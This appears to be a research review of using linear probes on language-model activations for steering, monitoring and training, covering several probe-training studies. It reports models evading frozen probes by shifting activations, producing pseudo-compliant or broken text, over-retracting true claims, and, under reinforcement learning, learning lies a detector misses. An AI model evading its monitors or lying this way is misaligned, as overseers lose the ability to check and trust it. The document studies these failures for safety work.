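w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

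Here Σ is the covariance within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance counts. In the earlier example with true and false statements, the reading for λ = 0 was h₁ − 0.8h₂. With λ = 5, which is the average variance of a component, it becomes h₁ − 0.4h₂. With λ = 50, it is about h₁ − 0.07h₂, which is nearly the difference of means.

For each direction, Sadeghi and Becker did two things:

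1. They used it as a probe and measured its AUC on new examples.
2. They steered with it, at whatever strength changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by a fixed KL divergence, and measured the effect on the concept. For truthfulness this was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment it was the change in its preference for positive over negative words.

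The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. The best probes lay near the point where λ equals the average variance per component, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ at least ten times larger. In 59 of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means than the best probes did. In 55 of these, the two sets of near-best directions did not overlap. The 60 combinations are not independent, since they come from three models and two datasets, but the agreement is still strong.

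How much a developer loses by steering with a probe depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, that gain nearly vanished in two of the three models. The finding that probing and steering favour different directions is therefore much better supported than any advice about which direction steers best.

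Probes also moved between models more reliably than steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text to carry directions across. A carried probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probe. For example, if the new model's probe has an AUC of 0.96, a carried probe that keeps 85% reaches 0.89. A carried difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. But AUC compresses differences near the top of its scale, and on a scale based on the distance between the groups, the carried probes kept only 65% to 79%. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss in steering.

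In a final experiment, Sadeghi and Becker asked factual questions and steered the models towards "I don't know" with a push of limited size. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where they had been wrong and given varying answers, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept repeating the same wrong answer. A random direction with the same side effect raised abstention on the uncertain errors by 1 to 9 points. Steering of this strength thus mostly changes answers that were already close to changing and has little effect on confident mistakes.

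### Why a good reader can be a poor writer

A probe has to separate the concept from everything else that varies in the activations. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.8h₂ helps the probe read the concept because it cancels the effect of formal wording. Adding the same direction to an activation needlessly lowers h₂.

Moving the average false statement, (−4, 0), 8 units along the difference of means takes it to (4, 0), the average of the true statements. Moving it the same distance along the probe's direction, (5, −4) scaled to length 1, takes it to about (2.2, −5.0). True and false statements differ on average only in the first component, which rises by 6.2 instead of 8. The second component ends up lower than in any statement in the training data, so nobody knows how it will affect the later layers.

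In the real models the mismatch was larger. The cosine between the best probes and the difference of means was roughly 0.25 to 0.46, compared with 0.78 in the example, and within the limit on side effects, the push along the probe direction could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Sadeghi and Becker tried predicting each direction's effect from these two quantities alone, assuming that only the part of the push along the difference of means mattered. Their predictions followed the measured curves closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but underestimated the effect for sentiment and for Gemma, so some of the push at right angles to the difference of means must also have had an effect.

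The probe's readings do not reveal the problem. In the example, the probe reads 6.2 for the activation at (2.2, −5.0), which is higher than for any true statement in the training data, and only 4 for the one at (4, 0). A developer who used the probe to choose between the two pushes would therefore pick the worse one.

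## Training a model's weights against a probe

Steering adds a direction chosen in advance, whereas training against a probe lets the optimiser find a change in the weights that lowers the probe's reading. The model first writes an answer, and the loss is then calculated from the activations for that finished text. Because picking a token is a discrete step with no gradient, the gradient contains information only about how to lower the reading for the same answer, not about how to write a different one. Behaviour changes as a side effect, because later layers use the altered activations to predict the next token. The optimiser may therefore change what the model writes, or only how the model represents what it writes.

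### Shifting the activations past a frozen probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, uses the loss

average of max(0, 1 + z) over the answer's tokens + β × KL

where a positive reading z means that the probe classifies a token as harmful or dishonest. A token with a reading of 2 adds 3 to the sum, one with −0.5 adds 0.5, and one with −1 or less adds nothing. This "hinge loss" stops pushing once a token is safely past the boundary, so it gives the optimiser no reason to drive readings to extremes. The KL penalty applies only to ordinary harmless exchanges, and β sets its strength.

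Suppose readings average 2 on harmful answers and −2 on harmless ones, and training adds a vector to every activation, lowering all readings by 4. The averages become −2 and −6. The probe loss for a typical token is now zero, but the model can still write the same harmful answers. The KL penalty may even help it do so, because on harmless text the penalty trains the later layers to cancel the shift's effect on the output. If the shift is the same for all texts, those layers will cancel its effect on harmful text too.

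Refitting the probe blocks this escape. The researcher runs the labelled examples through the changed model, where their readings have also fallen by 4, and fits the probe again. The boundary moves down by 4, harmful answers are back at 2, and their loss is back at 3. Rotating the harm direction doesn't help for long either, because the refitted probe follows it. The optimiser can still lower the loss in three ways:

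- The model can write answers whose activations resemble those of the harmless examples.
- It can stop representing the difference between the harmful and harmless examples.
- It can write text unlike any of the examples, on which the probe happens to give a low reading.

Only the first is what the developer wants, and even that depends on the examples.

### The harmfulness and honesty experiments

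The experiments needed models that misbehave. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusals. They had removed these by "abliteration", which deletes from a model the directions that mediate refusal. For honesty they used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. The harmfulness runs went as follows:

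1. Fit the probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset, BeaverTails, giving every token the label of its answer.
2. Give the model 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts from other datasets, let it answer, and read the activations at layer 19.
3. Update the model's weights once.
4. Keep the probe frozen, or update it by fitting it further on the same 1,500 answers, as the changed model now represents them.
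5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 50 times.

In a third version, the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after each update. In the honesty experiment, the labelled examples came from a part of Liars' Bench built on instructions to deceive. The loss combined probes from layers 20 to 35, and training lasted 30 steps.

The researchers compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 probes that read non-linear features, max(0, Eh + e). These features have the same form as an SAE's readings, but the researchers trained them to separate the two classes. A token counts as harmful if any of the 16 readings is positive, so the safe region is the part of the feature space on the safe side of all 16 boundaries. This region is a polytope, and *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the idea of using one as a safety constraint. The loss sums the violations of all 16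 boundaries, so lowering one reading is not enough.

The table gives StrongREJECT scores, which measure harmfulness from 0 to 1, on 40 harmful prompts not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets a score for how convincing and specific it is. In the "prefilled" columns, an attacker has begun the model's answer with a phrase of agreement. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and here it used 750 pairs.

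| Training | Mistral | Mistral, prefilled | Llama | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe, new each time | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Polytope, new each time | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
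| DPO | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness on a separate set of 100 prompts stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. Much as in the example above, the average readings for harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful average had crossed the boundary, and the two groups remained as separate as before.

With updated probes, harmfulness fell sharply and general ability hardly changed. The researchers chose only among checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions.

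The polytope's advantage is less certain than that of refitting. The updated polytope did better than the updated linear probe on both models, although both detected harmful text about equally well at the start. But with new probes at each step, the linear probe did better on Llama. Varying the number of probes in the polytope from 1 to 64 also made little difference.

The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, but some of that rotation may come from the fitting rather than from a change in the model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten toxicity probes to one unchanged model, each on a different set of 500 examples. The average cosine between the probes was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees.

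### What the models wrote instead

A model can get a lower StrongREJECT score without learning to refuse. The researchers sorted the models' responses into categories to see what had replaced the harmful answers, using simple rules to catch broken text and GPT-5-mini to classify the rest. At the selected checkpoints with updated probes, at most 1% of responses were explicit refusals.

Some responses were soft refusals, which turn the request into something harmless. The trained Llama responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by defining a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others were pseudo-compliance, which looks like the harmful answer but contains nothing usable. A script meant to hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency consisted mostly of variable names and calls to functions that don't exist. A large share of responses, particularly from Mistral,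 were broken. One response to a request for a strategy for posting fake reviews started normally and then counted up from 1 until it reached the length limit.

StrongREJECT gives all of these a low score, since none is both convincing and specific. Those low scores are right for preventing harm. But a user who asks for something dangerous gets no explanation, and someone with an innocent reason for asking gets a confusing answer instead of a clear refusal.

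The broken text is a case of extremal failure. The probe learned from coherent answers, both harmful and harmless, so its training data doesn't determine what its output should be on a list of numbers. The KL penalty didn't prevent the broken text, because it applied only to harmless exchanges. The researchers point out that a probe objective doesn't specify what a good response looks like.

It may also matter which good responses the model could already give. Abliteration had removed one of the two models' refusals, and the other had never been trained to refuse, so refusing was not an easy alternative for either. Qwen3-14B, in contrast, usually gives true answers when it isn't pressured to lie. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (Nanda, 2026) makes a similar point about training on internals in general. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution,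 so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. On this view, the ordinary Llama 3 might have learned to refuse more often instead of writing nonsense, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Honesty under pressure

The honesty experiments used MASK, a benchmark that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but not dishonest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that MASK first elicits a model's belief, then tests whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie.

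On 100 MASK prompts, Qwen3-14B's honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with the updated linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a polytope of linear probes. The answers remained coherent and relevant. Told to write a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented a declassified memo and a whistleblower. The model trained with the non-linear polytope replied that the claim was unfounded and described the fossil evidence. It also falsely claimed that the first skeleton had been mislabelled as *Diplodocus*, but the MASK honesty score doesn't reflect such mistakes.

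The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers also picked the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints using the same prompts as for the reported scores, which favours lucky results. The rises to 0.70 and 0.75 seem too large for luck alone, but the linear probe's gain of 0.16 is less certain. The gain also varied by type of prompt. Honesty about invented statistics stayed at 0.60 with the linear probe and rose to 0.90 with the non-linear polytope, but the linear probe did better on requests for disinformation.

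The probes may have taught the model to disobey instructions to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues found that probes trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest partly track obedience, and the probes here were trained on similar data. MASK prompts often press the model to lie, so a model that became less willing to follow such instructions would score as more honest. That may be a good way to become more honest in these cases, but it wouldn't help when a model lies without being told to. A general loss of obedience seems unlikely, since the average that had to stay within 5% of the original included an instruction-following test.

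A probe may be a useful training target even on data where it detects lies poorly. A linear probe fitted on the Liars' Bench examples had an AUC of only 0.73 on the original model's MASK data, so it didn't reliably separate lies from honest answers there. Training against probes fitted on those examples still made the model more honest on MASK, presumably by changing a broader tendency that affects its answers on both datasets. This is encouraging for the developer, but it makes the result of training hard to predict from the probe's test scores.

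### Attacks and further training

The trained models resisted several attacks, but some of the tests were weak. One used GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. Under this attack, the updated polytope kept StrongREJECT at 0.01 on Mistral and 0.07 on Llama. These low scores are not much evidence of resistance, because GCG had hardly any effect on the ordinary Llama 3 with its refusals intact (0.09 without the attack, 0.10 with it) and lowered the abliterated model's score from 0.76 to 0.34. The odd string presumably made the abliterated model's answers worse.

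Prefilling was a stronger test, since it raised the ordinary Llama 3's score from 0.09 to 0.59. The model trained with the updated polytope scored only 0.07 under the same attack. But neither attack was designed to get round this type of training, and the researchers say their results can't establish security.

They also tried abliterating the trained models. This raised the ordinary Llama 3 from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the models trained with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. But abliteration works by removing refusal, and these models hardly ever refuse. The test therefore shows that their safety doesn't depend on the usual refusal mechanism, but not how easily someone could remove whatever it does depend on.

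Ordinary fine-tuning appears to undo this training easily. The researchers fine-tuned four of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The updated-polytope model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the score of the model trained with a new linear probe at each step rose from 0.08 to 0.91. The ordinary Llama 3's score rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that further training overrides the small change they had made to a model that was otherwise still abliterated.

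This is the most serious limit they report. People train on internals partly in the hope of changing a model's dispositions, since training on outputs might change only its visible behaviour. In this experiment, Llama 3's conventional safety training lasted much better under harmless fine-tuning than the training against probes did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Llama 3's developers put far more training into its refusals than the 50 small updates used against the probes. But anyone who used this method would have to apply it last, or test the model again after every later change.

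### Preference pairs and direct penalties

Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments (October 2025) compare two ways of using a probe in training. The researchers gave toxic comments from online discussions to Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and asked it to respond. A text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not, and the researchers used logistic regression on these labels to find a toxicity direction in the average activation at layer 20. They kept this probe frozen throughout.

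In the first method, Wehner and Fritz had the original model write five responses to each of 10,000 comments. They used the probe to pick the least and most toxic of each five, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they also picked pairs with the text classifier. In the second method, they trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments and added a penalty based on the probe's reading. The second method is meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered data without becoming more toxic.

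They then measured the AUC of three sets of probes on the trained models: the probes used in training, held-out probes fitted before training, and new probes fitted after it. The original model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
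| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Prediction, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Prediction, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Prediction, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO with a frozen probe reduced toxicity by more than a third, although frozen probes failed in the harmfulness experiments. It probably worked because the gradient never passed through the probe. The probe made its choices from the original model's activations before training began, so shifting the activations could not improve the score. Wehner and Fritz propose instead that preference training gives the model an incentive to maintain the features that distinguish good responses from bad ones. The missing gradient doesn't explain why probes worked better after training on the probe's choices than on the classifier's, but this incentive might. However, these results come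 from a single run with noisy measurements, and with so few toxic responses an AUC can vary a good deal by chance.

The direct penalty reduced toxicity only from 38% to 35%, a difference of three responses on the 100 test prompts. Making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger brought no consistent improvement. The objective is part of the problem because it rewards the model both for predicting toxic comments well and for producing low toxicity readings on them. Since the text is fixed, the model can fully meet both goals only by changing how it represents the text. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered all the readings but left their order mostly intact, which is why the AUC hardly fell and a lower threshold would restore much of the probes' accuracy.

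Using ten probes instead of one made little difference to toxicity with either method. For the direct penalty, geometry may explain this. If ten probe directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.25 between each pair, a shift along their average direction lowers every reading by 0.57 per unit of length, compared with 1 for a shift aimed at a single probe. The optimiser can therefore lower all ten readings as much as it would lower one by moving the activations about 1.75 times as far. Even with an unlimited number of such probes, it would need to move the activations only twice as far.

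The same contrast between the two methods appears with deception. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that models trained by DPO stayed mostly truthful at any strength of KL penalty, while reinforcement learning needed a strong penalty to prevent deception.

### Whether a new probe still works afterwards

A common objection to training against probes is that it may destroy the developer's ability to check the result. In February 2026, Nanda expected this risk to be greater with refitted probes than with frozen ones. If a frozen probe fails, the developer can probably fit another after training. Repeated refitting puts pressure on the model to have no representation that any such probe could detect. Nanda also expected refitting to make the training more effective.

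The harmfulness and honesty experiments confirm Nanda's second expectation but, so far, not his first. New linear probes fitted on the models trained with updated probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For honesty, they had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Nanda worried that continued refitting would eventually break the ability to probe, and there were small signs of this. When the researchers fitted a new probe at every step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers, and the best AUC for Mistral with the polytope fell from 0.88 to 0.84. The experiments used 30 to 50 updates, so they don't show what would happen after thousands.

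In an older experiment, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect. A second classifier kept learning to detect race from the network's activations, while the network was trained to make it fail. By the end, this classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet a new classifier of the same design, trained on the same data after the network's training had ended, was right 56% of the time, and up to 63% in their other tests. The network had removed some of the information about race and kept the rest in a form that the second classifier couldn't detect. Because the tweets were fixed, the network could only change how it represented them, whereas a language model can also lower the loss by writing something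 else. That may be one reason why harmfulness stayed so easy to detect in the newer experiments. The older result shows why a developer should check a trained model with a new probe, even if the probe used in training was continually updated.

A high AUC from a new probe shows that the model represents the difference between honest and dishonest answers. It doesn't prove that the model is honest, because a model that always lied could represent that difference perfectly. In the harmfulness experiments, new probes also had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 after training with frozen probes, although those models still gave harmful answers, so the AUC doesn't distinguish the training that worked from the training that failed.

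These AUCs also come from held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. On three other sets of examples, the new probes for harmfulness still had AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00. The new probes for honesty scored 0.99 to 1.00 on other parts of Liars' Bench but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK. The models trained with the linear probe and the non-linear polytope still contradicted their beliefs on 37% and 30% of the MASK prompts, and a monitor with an AUC near 0.7 would miss many of those cases or raise many false alarms. The AUC on the original model was hardly better, so the training didn't cause this weakness, but it didn't remove it either.

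It is also unclear what the new harm probes detect. In the recipe for a "bomb" dish, one of them scored the word "bomb" highest. The researchers take this to mean that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally be a false alarm triggered by the word itself, like those Wang and colleagues found in probes for malicious prompts. If so, part of what survives training is the probe's sensitivity to vocabulary.

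### The labels that refitting depends on

Refitting works because it keeps the labelled texts fixed and lets the probe's direction change. However the activations move, the same 1,500 answers can be used to find where harmful and harmless text now lie. But refitting doesn't correct mistakes in the labels. If the labellers tended to mark harmful answers as harmless when they opened with a warning, every new version of the probe will learn to do the same, and training will favour such answers.

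Refitting a probe with old labels also requires that the labels remain true of the changed model. Labels for harmfulness mostly do, because instructions for a weapon are harmful whichever model reads them. Labels for dishonesty may not, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. The model that Nutter and colleagues trained directly on invented documents became much more likely to treat made-up things as real. When that model says such a thing exists, it may no longer be lying, and a probe refitted with the old labels would classify a sincere error as deception. Beliefs probably change little in a short run like the one on Qwen3-14B, but in a long one the developer would have to ask the model again what it believes and correct the labels.

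Even with good labels, refitting a probe doesn't fully restore its score. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the training rewarded correct code and wasn't aimed at any probe. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792.

The model may also start to write kinds of text that the labelled examples don't cover. The 1,500 answers don't show how to classify a list of numbers or a script full of imaginary functions, so refitting the probe on them can't fix this. A developer could have people or another model label the trained model's new answers and add them to the examples. This should close such gaps, but training would then also raise the model's score through any mistakes in the new labels.

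## Rewarding text with readings from a fixed model

A model trained through its own activations can lower a probe's reading without changing a word of what it writes. It loses that option if the reward comes from a probe on a separate, fixed model that processes its text. Reinforcement learning then changes the weights of the model in training (the writer) in proportion to

average of s(y) × ∇ log π(y)

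Here y is an answer the writer sampled, π(y) is the probability the writer gave it, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the writer's weights, and s(y) is the reward, usually minus the average reward for other answers to the same prompt. The update uses the reward only as a number, so no gradient passes through the probe, and two writers with different activations get the same reward for the same text.

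The fixed model and its probe never change, so the reading doesn't have to persist through training, but its validity is harder to ensure. As the writer learns, its text may become less like the examples used to fit the probe, and some of it may mislead the fixed model. The input searches described earlier found such text for fixed models fairly easily. Reinforcement learning is a similar search, but it can only find texts that the writer sometimes produces.

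The probe also measures only what the fixed model represents about the text. If the writer has information that the fixed model lacks, the probe may not distinguish a lie about it from any other plausible statement. Using the writer's starting version as the fixed model keeps this gap small, at least at first.

### A penalty on sycophancy

A reward model is itself a fixed model that processes text and scores it, so a developer can attach a probe to it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this to discourage sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Reward models trained on human preferences often favour it. They fitted a linear probe on a reward model's activations, using labelled examples of sycophantic and other answers, and replaced the reward R with

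R − λS

where S is the probe's reading. They set λ so that, among 32 answers to the same prompt, λS varied three quarters as much as R. They didn't train any weights. The model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems, and the adjusted reward picked the best.

The sycophancy test used three versions of each prompt, in which the user liked the poem, disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback for each stated opinion was more positive than the feedback for the neutral version. The "positivity gap" was the difference between how often this happened when the user liked the poem and when the user disliked it. Picking from more answers widened the gap under the ordinary reward and narrowed it under the adjusted one.

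If R and S are independent and normal, the best of 32 answers by the adjusted reward will be about 1.2 standard deviations less sycophantic than average. Its R will be about 1.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.1 without the penalty, so the penalty removes about a fifth of the gain in ordinary reward. The actual loss was probably larger, because the reward model favoured sycophancy.

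This was a mild test, because picking the best of 32 corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.5, far below the levels at which Gao and colleagues studied over-optimisation. The positivity gap would also close if the model praised every poem equally, which would not be an improvement.

### Four probes and a reward for corrections

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used rewards of this kind to train the weights of Gemma-3-12B-IT, aiming to reduce false claims (hallucinations) in its long answers. Checking each claim takes a web search, which is expensive to repeat millions of times, so they trained probes to imitate the check.

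Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and looked them up. It found 23% of them unsupported. Gemma then got a chance to reconsider each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded most of the resulting corrections and retractions. These labels served to train four probes on the original Gemma's activations:

- The localisation probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
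- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right part of a false claim.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.

Prasad and colleagues also make the argument, discussed earlier, that a simple probe leaves less room for error than a full reward model. But their probes, which are small attention networks, aren't very simple. The dimensions given for the classification probe imply more than ten million weights.

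Each training step went roughly as follows:

1. The model in training writes long answers to factual questions.
2. The original Gemma processes the answers, and the first two probes flag claims with at least a 0.7 probability of being false.
3. In a separate context, the model in training is shown a flagged claim and makes 32 attempts at dealing with it. In each attempt it keeps, corrects or retracts the claim and writes a short passage to follow it.
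4. The original Gemma processes these passages, and the retraction or correction probe scores them.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scored passages more likely.

The reward is a product of legibility, substance and the probe's score. The original Gemma, prompted as a judge, gives yes-or-no verdicts on the first two, so in practice they act as gates. An illegible passage earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0. Otherwise a correction earns the probe's probability, p, and a retraction earns

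0.65 × (p − λ)

with limits that keep very high and very low scores from counting. Retractions are easier than corrections, and without the factor of 0.65 the model might learn to retract everything. The number λ rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the total. If λ is 0.1, a retraction with p = 0.9 earns 0.52, less than a correction with p = 0.6.

Training ran for 360 steps of about 33,000 passages each. A KL penalty kept the model close to a reference version, but the researchers replaced that reference with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far it drifted in total.

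### Where the 58% comes from

The trained model makes 58% fewer false claims than the original. This headline figure is for the whole system, including the probes that run as the model writes and the corrections inserted into its answers. For each correction, the system also generates 32 candidates and uses the probes to choose one. The following breakdown uses the published results for each configuration, averaged over three runs.

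| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, after counting what the insertions themselves fix or spoil | 7.4 | 13 |

The changed weights alone account for 10 of the 58 percentage points. This was a side effect, because the reward scored only the short passages about flagged claims, not the long answers.

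The largest part, 35 points, comes from placing corrections in the text. After the model corrects itself in an answer, it makes fewer false claims in the rest of that answer. It also makes fewer claims altogether, about 59 per answer instead of 63. If all the missing claims would have been false, they would explain about two thirds of this part.

The last 13 points come from the false claims that the insertions resolve, minus the true claims that they wrongly correct or retract. When the probes flagged a true claim by mistake, the original Gemma kept it in over a third of cases, but the trained model almost never did. Keeping a claim always earned a reward of 0, so training taught the model to correct or retract claims whenever the probes flagged them, even if the claims were true.

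Training contributed roughly 25 percentage points to the reduction in false claims, not just 10, mostly by improving the corrections and retractions. With the same probes and its own corrections inserted, the untrained Gemma already made about 31% fewer false claims. The trained model made about 57% fewer, even without choosing among 32 candidates. In a single run, ordinary fine-tuning on the probes' training data achieved a 39% reduction with corrections inserted and had no effect on the answers when nothing was inserted.

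### Checks on the trained model

Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had learned to evade the probes. In one test, the probes chose among 32 candidate passages twice, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. In both cases, the chosen passages corrected about 23% of the caught errors and properly retracted about 32%, so training preserved the probes' ordering of passages. When frozen probes were applied to the model's own activations, the readings for harmful and harmless answers also stayed well separated, but the behaviour hardly improved. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, external grading showed that the behaviour also improved.

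With nothing inserted, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original model's, except on the general knowledge test MMLU, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

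The probes were less accurate in use than the classification probe's AUC of 0.94 suggests. That AUC was measured on claims Gemini had already marked, but in use the probes also had to find the claims, in text from the trained model. Of the claims they flagged while corrections were being inserted, 85% were false (precision), and they caught 56% of all false claims (recall). The model corrected 22% of the caught errors and retracted another 36%, so about a third of all false claims were caught and then corrected or retracted.

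The probes selected corrections better than Gemma's own ratings did. The untrained model wrote 256 candidate passages for each flagged claim. Choosing among them with the probes resolved about 34% of the errors, while choosing by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10 resolved about 22%. This is good evidence that the activations hold information about the quality of a correction that Gemma's ratings don't capture. In an earlier version of the project, training on those ratings increased false claims, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment with the final method.

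Probes are also cheaper. Over the first 300 steps, scoring passages with them cost about $3,800, whereas web searches by Gemini would have cost at least $344,000, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the labels used to train the probes, which would cost roughly $60,000 at the same price per search, assuming one search per request. With the labels included, the saving is about fivefold for a single training run, and it grows if developers reuse the probes.

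### What the experiment leaves open

The same Gemini model, with the same instructions, labelled the training data and graded the results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes will learn to accept it, training will favour it, and the final evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should catch gross errors but might miss an error that was rare until training made it common.

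In the paper's randomly chosen examples, many of the corrections deny the specific claim and then offer something more general. In one, the model had attributed a finding about cancer cells to "Weinberg et al. (2010)", then corrected this by saying that no such study existed and that numerous studies supported the general idea. Gemini graded the error as fixed. A general statement is easier to get right than the specific fact, so a reward for accuracy favours it. The judge of substance was supposed to prevent this, but a correction that failed its strictest test could still earn up to 0.65, which is a fairly good reward.

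Inserted corrections also disrupted the answer in about 3% of cases. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first corrected a false detail. It later wrote that it did not know the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

All the researchers work at Goodfire, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They tested one model on one task, and they acknowledge that further optimisation might make it easier to evade the probes than to learn the behaviour. The trained model stayed close to the original in its long answers, with a KL divergence of less than 0.02 per token on factual claims. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed model's readings can withstand this much optimisation, but not how much more they could withstand.

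### Lie detectors when lying pays

The reward in *Features as Rewards* was never higher for a false claim than for a true one. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave studied the harder case in which a lie gets a higher reward than the truth if it goes undetected. This can happen in ordinary preference training when raters prefer a pleasing answer without noticing that it is false.

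Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The lie detector was a logistic regression on the activation of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the answer. They trained it on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. They assigned a value of 1 to a truthful answer, −1 to a detected lie and 2 to an undetected lie. They then turned these values into noisy preferences between pairs of answers, so that an undetected lie was preferred to a truthful answer 73% of the time.

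DPO trained the writer directly on the labelled pairs. Reinforcement learning first trained a reward model on the pairs, then used that model's scores to train the writer on its own answers. In both methods, the detector affected training only through the labels.

The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. GPT-4o decided which answers were lies.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
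|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the outcome changed abruptly with the quality of the detector. When it caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers. A simple calculation shows that they must have learned which lies would pass. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

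2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Indiscriminate lying earns more than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. At t = 0.7, it would earn −0.1, so a model gained by lying only if it had found the kinds of lie the detector missed. The trained models evaded the detector nearly every time.

DPO gave the writer less opportunity to do this, because it used one fixed pair of answers per question and never scored the writer's own lies. The writer's rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. The original Llama lied in about 22% of its answers on the same test, so DPO mostly kept the writer from learning to exploit the labels but didn't make it much more honest.

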